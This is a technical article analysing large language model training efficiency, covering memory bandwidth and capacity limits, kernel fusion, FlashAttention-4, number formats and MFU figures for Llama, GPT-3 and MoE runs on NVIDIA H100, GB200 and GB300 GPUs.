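The optimizer update moves 30 bytes per parameter for perhaps a dozen FLOP, but it runs only once per step. If the GPUs divide the update evenly, the time it takes relative to the rest of the step doesn't depend on how many GPUs there are. Updating all of Llama 3 405B moves 12.2 TB, which would take one H100 3.6 seconds at full bandwidth. In that time, an H100 delivering 400 TFLOP/s could train on about 600 tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the update adds 0.015% to the step time.

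For DeepSeek-V3, the update takes as long as processing about 11,000 tokens, or 0.3% of the same batch, because it covers all 685 billion parameters while each token uses only 37 billion. Dividing the update evenly across GPUs matters more than the choice of model. If 100 data-parallel copies of Llama 3 405B each updated every parameter, the update's time would rise a hundredfold, to 1.5% of the step.

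### The share that does not shrink

Traffic that stays in 16 or 32 bits takes a growing share of the step as the matrix products around it speed up. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect. If 80% of a step speeds up fourfold and the other 20% doesn't change:

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 2.5

The unchanged part now takes half of the step instead of a fifth. Even infinitely fast matrix products could not make the step more than 5 times as fast.

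This example applies to a change of number format on the same chip. A new chip also has faster memory, so bandwidth-limited work speeds up too. Suppose an H100 spends 80% of an FP8 step on compute-limited work and 20% on bandwidth-limited work. Moving to NVFP4 on Rubin would speed up the first part by as much as 17.7 times and the second by 5.7 times. The whole step would run 12.5 times as fast, and the bandwidth-limited share would rise from 20% to 44%. The overall speedup is an upper bound because it ignores networks, idle gaps and any work that stays in BF16. Even in a run where every large matrix product is compute-limited, bandwidth could keep Rubin from realizing almost a third of its compute gain.

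Measured gains from lower precision are smaller than either example. For large MoE models, NVIDIA reports that FP8 improves end-to-end performance by about 10% to 25%, depending on the hardware. If matrix products took half of a BF16 step and all ran twice as fast, the gain would be 33%. Doubling the speed of only 18% to 40% of the step would produce the reported gain of 10% to 25%.

The difference has several causes. The conversions add work that BF16 training doesn't have. Small expert matrix products gain less than large ones. NVIDIA's recipes also keep the output layer and usually attention in higher precision. They run the router, which chooses the experts for each token, in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't change its choices.

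### Kernel fusion

Software can reduce much of the memory traffic that changing the number format does not affect. A GPU runs a training step as a series of kernels, programs that each perform one operation. By default, each kernel writes its result to HBM and the next one reads it back. Kernel fusion combines neighbouring operations into one kernel that keeps the intermediate values on the chip.

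When a residual addition, the normalization after it and the conversion to one FP8 copy run as three separate kernels, they move 6, 4 and 3 bytes per value, or 13 in total. A fused kernel cuts this by almost half, to 7 bytes, because it only reads the two 16-bit inputs and writes the FP8 result and the 16-bit sum for the next residual addition. The CPU also launches one kernel instead of three.

NVIDIA's library fuses conversion with normalization and with activation functions. As of March 2026, the company's engineers were also developing single kernels that multiply by an expert's weights, apply the activation function and convert the result for the next multiplication.

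Even with fusion, the software must store or recompute the activations that the backward pass needs. If a whole tensor shares one scale factor, the software also has to read through the tensor to find its largest value before converting any of it. MXFP8 avoids this extra pass because each block of 32 values has its own scale, which a kernel can choose from data it already holds. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 but adds a scale for the whole tensor. NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe also mixes neighbouring values to spread out extreme ones, and it rounds gradients randomly to avoid bias. NVIDIA considers aggressive fusion necessary to limit the overhead of these steps.

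Attention gained the most from fusion. It multiplies queries by keys to score every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and multiplies the weights by the values. For one attention head of width 128 and a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the first product has an intensity of 124 FLOP per byte if the software writes all 67 million scores to HBM. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the scores in small tiles and never stores the full matrix. If each input and output crosses the HBM interface once, the intensity of the forward pass is half the sequence length, or about 4,100 FLOP per byte, which is high enough that HBM bandwidth no longer limits it.

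### Limits inside the chip

Fused attention runs into other limits inside each streaming multiprocessor. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that each multiprocessor's Tensor Cores went from 4,096 BF16 FLOP per clock cycle on the H100 to 8,192 on the B200. The small shared memory that feeds them still delivers 128 bytes per cycle, and the unit that calculates exponentials, which softmax needs once per score, still handles 16 per cycle.

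The paper applies the roofline method to these units instead of to HBM. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys at head width 128, the forward pass does two matrix products:

Tensor Cores: 4 × 128 × 128 × 128 ÷ 8,192 = 1,024 cycles

exponentials: 128 × 128 ÷ 16 = 1,024 cycles

On an H100 the Tensor Cores would need 2,048 cycles for this tile, twice as long as the exponentials. On a B200 the two are equal, so any delay in softmax leaves the Tensor Cores idle. The backward pass has a different bottleneck:

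| Cycles on a B200 | Tensor Cores | Shared memory | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1,024 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Backward pass | 2,560 | 3,328 | 1,024 |
| Backward pass, multiprocessors working in pairs | 2,560 | 2,688 | 1,024 |

FlashAttention-4 reorganizes the work around these bottlenecks. In the forward pass, the Tensor Cores process one tile while the general-purpose cores apply softmax to another. The code also calculates 10–25% of the exponentials without the dedicated unit. It splits each exponent into a whole part and a fraction, then writes the whole part directly into the bits of the result and evaluates a polynomial for the fraction. The polynomial is less accurate than the dedicated unit, but rounding the result to BF16 hides nearly all the difference.

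FlashAttention-4 also rescales its partial results only when the required factor exceeds 256, whereas earlier versions did so whenever a larger score appeared, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. In the backward pass, pairs of multiprocessors share their inputs, which reduces shared-memory time to 5% above Tensor Core time.

Zadouri and colleagues timed the code on sequences of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, 71% of the B200's dense BF16 peak, and its forward pass ran 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's attention library at the time. Newer releases of that library use many of the same techniques and perform about as well. Large plain matrix products usually reach only 80–85% of the peak, so 71% is a strong result for an operation that computes a softmax between two matrix products.

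The hardware can run attention faster than FlashAttention-4 does. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a later version that was 7.3% faster on average across FlashAttention-4's BF16 tests at head width 128. Language models use causal attention, where each token attends only to earlier ones. For this type, the backward pass was 8.0% faster and the forward pass was 1.5% slower.

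Lower precision makes the imbalance worse. In FP8 the Tensor Cores would need only 512 cycles for the forward tile, while the exponentials would still take 1,024. NVIDIA doubled the exponential rate in the B300 and GB300. NVIDIA's *Making Softmax More Efficient with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* reports 10.0 trillion 32-bit exponentials per second on a GB300, compared with 4.9 trillion on a GB200, and about 35% faster FP8 attention in the forward pass. The attention speedup is well short of double, presumably because softmax also has to find maxima, sum rows and convert formats, none of which uses the exponential unit.

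The effect on a whole step depends on sequence length. At 8,000 tokens, attention is around a tenth of the FLOP, so a moderate loss slows the step only slightly. But BF16 attention gains nothing from the faster FP8 and NVFP4 arithmetic, so on Rubin even that tenth cuts the NVFP4 ceiling almost in half. This gives developers a reason to move attention to lower precision as well, and *FLAMIA* (2026) provides 8-bit and 4-bit attention kernels for training on Blackwell.

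### Kernel measurements on the B200 and B300

Independent tests broadly confirm that large matrix products on Blackwell come close to the practical limit in every format. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured 1,926 TFLOP/s in BF16, 3,851 in FP8 and 7,700 in FP4 on a B200. Each figure is 86% of the dense peak for the HGX version. (The paper gives 96%, because it assumes a lower theoretical peak.)

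These numbers may be unreliable. Another table in the paper lists only 482 TFLOP/s for BF16, and the H200 speeds are 50% above that chip's dense peak. The speeds also double exactly from one format to the next, which is better than the 1.8x and 3.4x speedups that Pedersen and colleagues measured on a GB200. Their measurements seem a safer guide.

In the same tests, the B200 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1.55 times as fast as the H200. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's peak BF16 throughput and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. If either arithmetic or memory bandwidth had been the only limit, the speedup should have been at least 1.7. Part of the time must have gone to something that neither faster arithmetic nor faster HBM improves.

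*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports a much larger effect of this kind. It compares eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers, whose chips have the same BF16 peak and bandwidth, on two image models. ViT-Large, a transformer made up of a few large matrix products, trained 16% faster on the B300, and both chips drew over 90% of their power limits. On ResNet-50, which runs many small kernels, the B300 processed 6,800 images per second and drew only 46% of its power limit, while the B200 processed 20,300 images per second.

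Zand and colleagues argue that a GPU busy with arithmetic or memory traffic should draw close to full power, so the B300 was probably idle between kernels. The images were already in GPU memory, which rules out slow data loading. The remaining possible causes are the time the CPU needs to launch each kernel and software not yet tuned for the new chip, and the tests can't distinguish between them. The 16% advantage on ViT-Large is less certain because it comes from single runs, and a second B200 server was 14% faster than the first when running the same model without training it.

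Launch delays can slow language model training too, especially for MoE models with many small operations. NVIDIA reduced these delays for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s with CUDA Graphs, which record sequences of kernels and replay them with a single command. This sped up training by 10%. When a profile shows low Tensor Core activity, the idle time may come from HBM, shared memory, the exponential unit, the network or the CPU. More HBM bandwidth would help only with the first of these, so low activity alone is not evidence of a memory wall.

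### How memory capacity affects speed

The replayed kernels needed about 7 GB of extra memory per GPU, one of many cases where spare memory capacity can make training faster. A standard setup with BF16 weights and Adam stores 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a 32-bit gradient, 4 for the master weight and 8 for the two moments. For Llama 3 405B that comes to 7,290 GB, which would take 92 H100s or 26 Rubin GPUs to hold, before any tokens are processed. If *d* data-parallel copies split the master weights and moments evenly among themselves, each copy stores 6 + 12/*d* bytes per parameter.

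Activations take additional memory, which grows with the number of tokens processed. NVIDIA puts it at 5,575 GB for Llama 3 405B with a sequence of 8,000 tokens. That looks like a worst case. It is about 330 bytes per layer for each of the 16,384 values that represent a token, so it probably includes the full attention scores, which FlashAttention never stores.

A breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 is closer to a real run. On 256 GPUs, with the experts spread over groups of 64, each GPU needs 36.4 GB for weights and gradients, 32.1 GB for master weights and moments, and 131.0 GB for activations. The total of 199.5 GB would fit on a GB300 or Rubin GPU. It narrowly exceeds a GB200's capacity and is two and a half times an H100's. NVIDIA lists several ways to reduce it:

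| Measure | Memory saved per GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply routing weights earlier, so that expert outputs need no storage | 26.3 GB | None |
| Recompute selected cheap operations | 42.4 GB | Under 5% more compute |
| Store the inputs of matrix products in FP8 | About 16 GB | Lower precision |
| Store Adam's moments in 16 bits | 10–12 GB | Negligible effect on training |
| Keep optimizer data in CPU memory between updates | 15–20 GB | 0.1–0.2 seconds per step |

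If the first four memory reductions add up in full, the total falls to about 104 GB. That would fit on an H200 but not on an H100, which has the same peak compute. A team with H100s would need further reductions, and the remaining options have greater drawbacks.

Full recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic, and this extra work doesn't count towards MFU. In an MoE model, it also sends every token to its experts again.

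The alternative is to split the model more finely, which has different costs:

- Doubling tensor parallelism from 8 to 16 GPUs lowers the intensity of the Llama 3 feed-forward product from 3,000 to about 2,070 FLOP per byte. That is still high, but on H100s the partial results now have to cross the slower network between servers in every layer.
- More pipeline stages mean more waiting. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1) of the step. For 64 pieces, going from 8 stages to 16 raises the idle share from 10% to 19%. More elaborate schedules reduce it.
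- Processing fewer tokens at a time saves activation memory, but it also gives each expert fewer tokens per load of its weights. For a DeepSeek-V3 expert, going from 1,024 tokens to 512 lowers the intensity from 623 to 387 FLOP per byte.

In this last case, a shortage of memory capacity causes a shortage of memory bandwidth. At 387 FLOP per byte, the expert is still compute-limited on an H100 in BF16, but with much less margin for inefficient code.

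Freeing GPU memory can raise throughput by allowing a better layout. In tests with Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from Alibaba, NVIDIA moved some activations to CPU memory during the forward pass and fetched them back for the backward pass. This freed enough memory for the engineers to stop splitting weight matrices between pairs of GPUs and to spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16. Delivered throughput rose from 800 to 920 TFLOP/s, while memory use barely changed, from 172 to 175 GB per GPU. On DeepSeek-V3, where the layout stayed the same, moving activations to the CPU saved 18 GB and reduced throughput by 1.6%.

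Extra capacity helps most when it lets a team drop a workaround that slows training. Once the model fits in its best layout without recomputation, more memory adds little speed, so the gain from a larger HBM depends on the model and the number of GPUs. The Llama 3.1 training benchmarks on the GB200 and GB300 test this directly because the GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 but 50% more capacity.

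## Large training runs on the H100 generation

Large language models trained on A100s between 2021 and 2024 reached about 27% to 55% MFU. Most disclosed H100 runs fall in the same range, although the H100 has only about half the A100's memory bandwidth per FLOP in BF16.

### Utilization on A100s and TPU v4s

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known early figure of 52% of peak for a model with 1 trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s. This figure is inflated by recomputation. The paper's formula for training time, also given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6 because it counts a repeated forward pass. The 52% is therefore hardware utilization, and the MFU was about 39%.

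The same correction applies to Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and Microsoft. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 126 TFLOP/s per GPU on 2,240 A100s. Each step processed 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens in 60.1 seconds, so the model's own computation accounts for 94 TFLOP/s per GPU, three-quarters of the reported figure.

*MLSYSIM* (2026) lists both measures for Google's PaLM. The next table puts all the runs on the same basis, using 16-bit peaks of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 275 TFLOP/s for Google's TPU v4.

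| Model | Chips | Hardware utilization | MFU | Delivered TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-trillion-parameter test model, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% | 39% | 122 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 40% | 30% | 94 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, 2022 | 3,360 A100s | 36% | 27% | 85 |
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 57.8% | 46.2% | 127 |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100s | – | 49.5% | 154 |
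| 175B test model at ByteDance, 2024 | 12,288 A100s | – | 55.2% | 172 |

*Democratizing AI* (2025) compares the 52%, 36% and 55.2% figures as if they measured the same thing. When measured consistently, utilization improved much more over those years than that comparison shows.

The last row comes from *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's training software. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software reached 41.2% utilization on the same 12,288 GPUs with the same batch size. Part of ByteDance's advantage came from changing the model, for example by running the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel.

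### Meta's Llama 3 405B run

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in BF16 on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives three configurations, each with a batch of 16 million tokens:

| GPUs | Sequence length | Sequences per data-parallel copy | Delivered TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU (BF16 peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 32 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 16 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 16 | 380 | 38% |

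All three split each matrix over the 8 GPUs of a server and the layers over 16 pipeline stages. Doubling the number of GPUs doubled the number of data-parallel copies. Because the total batch stayed the same, each copy had half as many sequences to send through its pipeline.

A simple pipeline with 16 stages and 16 sequences would leave each GPU idle for 48% of the step. Meta reduced this by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, so that work reaches it sooner. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, report that the remaining idle time was 5% of compute time with 32 sequences and 12% with 16. This predicts the slower speed almost exactly:

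430 × 1.05 ÷ 1.12 = 403 TFLOP/s

Memory bandwidth and computation per token were unchanged, so the lower utilization on the larger cluster came mostly from the fixed batch size.

For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which divided each sequence among 16 GPUs. Before computing attention, each GPU collects the keys and values from the others in its group. Chu and colleagues profiled such jobs on 8,000 GPUs and found that this exchange held up computation for 7.6% of the time. About two-thirds of that delay was spent waiting for the slowest GPU. Llama 3's tokens attend only to others in the same document, so a GPU has more work when its share of the text comes from long documents. The slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest.

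MFU fell slightly, but tokens per second fell more because long sequences need more arithmetic per token. If Meta counts half of the attention term, speed fell from about 158 to 94 tokens per second per GPU.

### Interruptions and the average over the whole run

In one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these stops for maintenance and updates. It attributes about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM faults. A single failure can stop all 16,384 GPUs because they run synchronously.

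Meta kept effective training time above 90% despite interruptions, so each interruption took less than 17 minutes of training time on average. At 41% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and 90% effective training time, the run would use about 37% of its rated capacity. ByteDance also reports effective training time above 90% for a production run that used more than 10,000 GPUs and restarted over 100 times in several weeks.

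Dividing the model's training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by Meta's total of 30.84 million GPU-hours gives a lower average of 342 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the BF16 peak. At a steady 400 TFLOP/s, the same work would take 26.4 million GPU-hours. Interruptions can explain most of the difference. The rest may come from slower phases, such as early training with smaller batches, or from GPU time outside the main run.

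### What limited Llama 3 on the H100

A comparison with Llama 2, which Meta trained on A100s, suggests that memory bandwidth was not the main limit on Llama 3's training speed. At @Scale (2024), an engineering conference, Meta reported almost three times as many TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 3 as for Llama 2. That is close to the 3.2-fold rise in peak BF16 throughput from the A100 to the H100. If bandwidth had limited both runs, the gain should have been close to the 1.6-fold rise in bandwidth, unless the newer software moved far fewer bytes. Meta's software improved between the two runs, so the comparison is rough.

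Memory capacity had a clearer effect. Meta originally planned 128 layers but removed one layer each from the first and last pipeline stages, which also hold the model's large input and output tables. In a scaled-down test, this cut peak memory use by 5 GB and raised throughput by 6.5%. It also left enough room to store all the activations, which raised throughput by 17.5% compared with recomputing them.

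In another test, on about 2,000 GPUs, splitting matrices over 4 GPUs instead of 8 made training about 10% faster because it reduced communication. The narrower split needs more memory per GPU, so Chu and colleagues recommend more HBM capacity. They also ask for enough bandwidth relative to compute, since splitting a model over many GPUs makes its matrix products smaller. However, they report no comparable measurement of how much a lack of bandwidth slowed Llama 3's training.

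### Software gains on unchanged H100s

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, includes a test on an internal NVIDIA cluster that trained GPT-3 175B on the same number of H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, MFU rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8.

The published costs confirm that the FP8 figures use the FP8 dense peak. At $1.42 per GPU-hour and 54.2 cents per million tokens, each GPU trained on 728 tokens per second in December. This requires about 786 TFLOP/s, or 39.7% of 1,979. The following delivered throughputs use that peak for FP8 and 989 TFLOP/s for BF16:

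| Model | H100s | BF16 MFU | BF16 TFLOP/s | FP8 MFU | FP8 TFLOP/s | FP8 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 | 128 | 34% | 336 | 29.5% | 584 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 | 128 | 54% | 534 | 39.5% | 782 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | 54% | 534 | 43% | 851 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 539 | 38.1% | 754 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 531 | 35.5% | 703 | 1.32 |

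GPT-3 utilization rose above 34% during the year on the same Tensor Cores and HBM, so the hardware had not limited it to 34%. Patel and Nishball credit improvements including faster matrix kernels and communication code that used fewer of the chip's multiprocessors.

Some of the gain could still have come from relieving a bandwidth limit, since fused kernels move less data, but the difference between the formats suggests that this part was small. Operations that keep their data in 16 or 32 bits take about as long in an FP8 run as in a BF16 run, so speeding them up should save the same time in both. However, the time a GPU needed per PFLOP fell by 1.10 seconds in BF16 (from 2.97 to 1.87) and by only 0.43 seconds in FP8 (from 1.71 to 1.28). Faster matrix products would produce a difference like this, because they take about twice as long in BF16. The inference is rough, since engineers may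 have improved the kernels for the two formats at different rates.

ByteDance's tests on 256 A100s support the same conclusion. Successive changes raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%. Overlapping communication with computation added 6.2 percentage points, and changes to the layers added 5.6. More efficient operators, including fused normalization and activation kernels, added 1.7 points. The A100 has more bandwidth per FLOP than the H100, so fusion might raise MFU more on the H100.

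Layout also affects performance on a given chip. Patel and Nishball found that GPT-3 ran better with its matrices split over 4 GPUs than over 8, which they attribute to higher arithmetic intensity. For one 2,048-token sequence, multiplying by a 12,288 × 12,288 weight matrix has an intensity of about 1,120 FLOP per byte on each GPU when the matrix is split over 4 GPUs, and 820 when it is split over 8. Both are far above the H100's ridge point of 295, so the gain probably came from less communication and better use of the Tensor Cores rather than from reducing demand on HBM bandwidth.

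The best large-model result, 54% of peak, is about two-thirds of the 80–85% that plain matrix products reach. Smaller models do only slightly better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports training 6.9-billion-parameter models at 558 TFLOP/s per H100, which is 56% of the BF16 peak and 70% of the 794.5 TFLOP/s it gives as the achievable rate for matrix products.

Llama 3 405B ran a third faster in these benchmarks than in Meta's own run on 16,384 GPUs. Newer software explains part of this, but the benchmarks also increased the batch size with the number of GPUs (weak scaling), while Meta kept its batch fixed. Eliminating Meta's pipeline idle time would raise its 400 TFLOP/s per GPU to about 448, closing roughly a third of the gap. The benchmarks' steady 54% utilization from 576 to 2,304 GPUs is therefore weak evidence that a run with a fixed batch could reach 54% on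 16,384.

### Why FP8 trains faster at a lower MFU

Switching to FP8 doubles the peak throughput used to calculate MFU, but actual throughput in the later benchmarks rose by only 32% to 59%. MFU therefore falls even though each GPU trains on more tokens per second. In December 2024, the FP8 run of GPT-3 had an MFU 14.5 percentage points lower than the run without FP8, but it finished the same work in 32% less time.

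If part of the BF16 step runs twice as fast in FP8 and the rest doesn't change, a total speedup of 1.46 means the unchanged part took 37% of the BF16 step and takes 54% of the shorter FP8 step. For Llama 3 405B, the same calculation gives 26% and 41%. The larger model has bigger matrix products, so faster arithmetic speeds up a larger share of its step.

The unchanged part includes work limited by memory bandwidth, as well as communication, idle time and any arithmetic that stays in BF16. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) notes that recipes giving each small block of values its own scale factor also need slower kernels.

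The overhead of converting values to FP8 matters less as models grow and matrix products take up more of the step, according to *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on consumer GPUs. When the software recomputes whole layers, the extra conversion buffers can make an FP8 run use more memory than a BF16 run.

FP8 training also slowed more with scale. When Llama 3 70B training went from 64 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell 7% in FP8 but only 1.5% in BF16, with the same layout and the same batch size per copy of the model. Patel and Nishball give no cause, but a likely one is that shorter FP8 computations leave less time to send gradients over the network while the GPUs compute.

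### Mixture-of-experts runs on Hopper

The largest FP8 training run with a disclosed speed is that of Llama 4 Behemoth, an MoE model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU on 32,000 GPUs, but doesn't give the MFU or the type of GPU. If the GPUs were H100s, as seems likely, the MFU was 20% against the FP8 peak, or 39% against the BF16 peak.

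Behemoth thus delivered slightly less compute per GPU than Llama 3 405B had in BF16. The larger cluster and the communication between experts probably cancelled out the benefit of FP8, though Meta doesn't report their separate effects. Meta never released the model, and Lockwood's *llama 4* attributes its cancellation to poor performance.

*MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on ByteDance's MoE training. The training used H800s, which are NVIDIA Hopper GPUs like the H100, with the same peak compute but slower NVLink. A model with 352 billion total parameters reached 32.5% MFU (321 TFLOP/s per GPU) on 240 GPUs and 27.9% (276 TFLOP/s per GPU) on 1,440, against a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. As in Meta's run, the batch size stayed fixed, so pipeline idle time grew with the number of GPUs.

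ByteDance's work mainly targeted communication, which took 32% of total training time in an earlier internal model. By changing the layout and overlapping communication with computation, ByteDance trained the 352-billion-parameter model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, again on fixed hardware.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless make one of the most direct arguments for a memory wall in training. They trained Mixtral 8×7B, a smaller MoE model, on 32 GPUs of three types and found that MFU fell as peak compute rose:

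| GPU | BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | HBM bytes per thousand FLOP | NVLink bytes per thousand FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 27 | 6.1 |
| A100 | 312 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

They explain that routing tokens to experts and rearranging them in memory takes little arithmetic, so only more memory bandwidth speeds them up. They add that matrix products also become less efficient because they depend on loading data from memory.

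The first explanation is convincing, since such operations are far below the ridge point on any of these chips. The second is less convincing for Mixtral, whose experts are 14,336 wide, seven times as wide as DeepSeek-V3's. If 8 GPUs share one 8,192-token sequence, each expert receives about 2,000 tokens and performs some 1,250 FLOP per byte, four times the H800's ridge point. NVLink bandwidth per FLOP differs even more between the chips than HBM bandwidth per FLOP does, so some of the decline may come from NVLink, although ByteDance's software hides much of the communication.

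### Runs without published utilization

DeepSeek described its V3 run on H800s in detail, but most frontier labs disclose much less. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) says that OpenAI released no details of the infrastructure behind GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear to have published an MFU for any frontier run, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since PaLM. ByteDance gives no MFU for its largest disclosed MoE run, which trained a model with 20 billion active parameters on more than 10,000 GPUs for months.

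The known figures therefore come from companies that chose to publish them, often for benchmarks their engineers had tuned, and they probably overstate typical utilization on Hopper chips. Pedersen and colleagues calculated a less selective measure for these chips, the average of 608 jobs in NVIDIA's own fleet.

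## Llama 3.1 training benchmarks on the H100, GB200 and GB300

Meta, ByteDance and SemiAnalysis measured different models with different software and cluster sizes, so their results are a poor basis for comparing chips. NVIDIA's *Performance*, the benchmark page for its Megatron Bridge library of ready-made training setups, allows a closer comparison. It gives speeds for the same few models on successive chips and software releases.

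NVIDIA's engineers tuned these runs for its own hardware, and the throughput figures exclude failures and restarts. The runs of the larger Llama models use 64 to 1,024 GPUs. The figures are useful for comparing chips but probably overstate what a typical run achieves. The H100 throughput for Llama 3.1 405B is about twice what Meta reached in its production run on 16,384 GPUs, although Meta trained in BF16.

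### Llama 3.1 405B on three chips

The next table gives delivered TFLOP/s per GPU for this model from two NVIDIA releases, one published in February 2026 and the other, *Performance*, in June 2026. Each MFU is the delivered rate divided by the dense peak in the same row.

| Chip and format | Dense peak, TFLOP/s | Delivered, February | MFU, February | Delivered, June | MFU, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
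| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 784 | 39.6% | 822 | 41.5% |
| GB200, FP8 | 5,000 | 2,063 | 41.3% | 2,129 | 42.6% |
| GB300, FP8 | 5,000 | 2,585 | 51.7% | 2,646 | 52.9% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 10,000 | 2,734 | 27.3% | 2,944 | 29.4% |
| GB300, NVFP4 | 15,000 | 3,428 | 22.9% | 3,575 | 23.8% |

All the runs use a batch of 1,536 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 12.6 million tokens. The H100 runs use 1,024 GPUs and the others use 256. In June the H100s took 38 seconds per step, compared with 47 seconds for the GB300s in FP8 and 35 in NVFP4. In NVFP4, a quarter as many GB300s can train this model slightly faster than the H100s. The reported speeds imply about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per token, which matches the standard formula with the attention term halved. Counting attention in full would raise every MFU in the table by about 4%.

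In FP8, the GB200 delivers 2.6 times the H100's throughput, close to the 2.5-fold rise in peak FLOP/s, so MFU barely changes. This doesn't show what limited the H100. Memory bandwidth also rose by a factor of 2.4 and NVLink speed doubled, so nearly any mix of limits would have produced a similar gain.

In the February figures, the GB300 delivers 3.3 times the H100's FP8 throughput with the same 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth. So HBM bandwidth can't have been the only limit on the H100, unless the GB300 run moved much less data per token.

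With NVFP4, the GB300 reaches 4.4 times the H100's FP8 throughput, about 58% of the 7.6-fold increase in rated peak throughput. The shortfall comes from the change of format. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 doubles the peak on a GB200 and triples it on a GB300, but in February it raised measured throughput by only 33% on both. In June it raised throughput by 38% on the GB200 and 35% on the GB300. The GB300's 50% higher NVFP4 peak has little visible effect on this model.

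### Why MFU is lower in NVFP4

The NVFP4 percentage is low partly because it is calculated against a peak that a mixed-precision run can't reach. NVIDIA's example of NVFP4 training for Llama 3.1 8B keeps the last four layers in BF16, in addition to the attention and output layers that usually stay in higher precision.

If the 405B run follows the same recipe, about 7.5% of its FLOP stay in BF16: 4% for attention, 3% for the last four of the 126 layers and 0.5% for the output layer. On a GB300, the minimum time for the arithmetic is then

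time per PFLOP = 0.075 ÷ 2.5 + 0.925 ÷ 15 = 0.030 + 0.062 = 0.092 seconds

This gives a ceiling of 10.9 PFLOP/s, which raises the June result's MFU from 24% to 33%. The same adjustment for FP8, with only attention and the output layer in BF16, raises MFU from 53% to 55%. The unadjusted percentages therefore overstate the difference between the formats, but a large difference remains.

At 3,575 TFLOP/s in NVFP4, a GB300 takes 0.28 seconds per PFLOP, about 0.19 seconds more than the minimum. In FP8, the excess is 0.17 seconds. NVFP4 shortened the arithmetic but not the rest of the step, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. On the GB200, the excess fell from 0.26 seconds in FP8 to 0.22 in NVFP4. Some of the excess is probably time spent on matrix products that run below their peak rate, which also speed up in a faster format.

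Communication between GPUs can't account for all of the excess. In the Llama 3.1 8B example, a single GB300 reached about 1,399 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 56% of its peak, even though it had no other GPU to communicate with. This was a short tutorial run on synthetic data, so careful tuning might improve the figure. But the result suggests that a large part of the loss arises within the GPU or in the software that controls it.

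### The GB200 and GB300 as a natural experiment

The GB200 and GB300 have the same memory bandwidth, NVLink speed and peak FP8 throughput. The GB300 has 50% more memory, computes exponentials about twice as fast, and has a maximum power of 1,400 watts instead of 1,200. Its 25% higher FP8 training throughput on Llama 3.1 405B must come from these changes or from better software settings rather than from more bandwidth.

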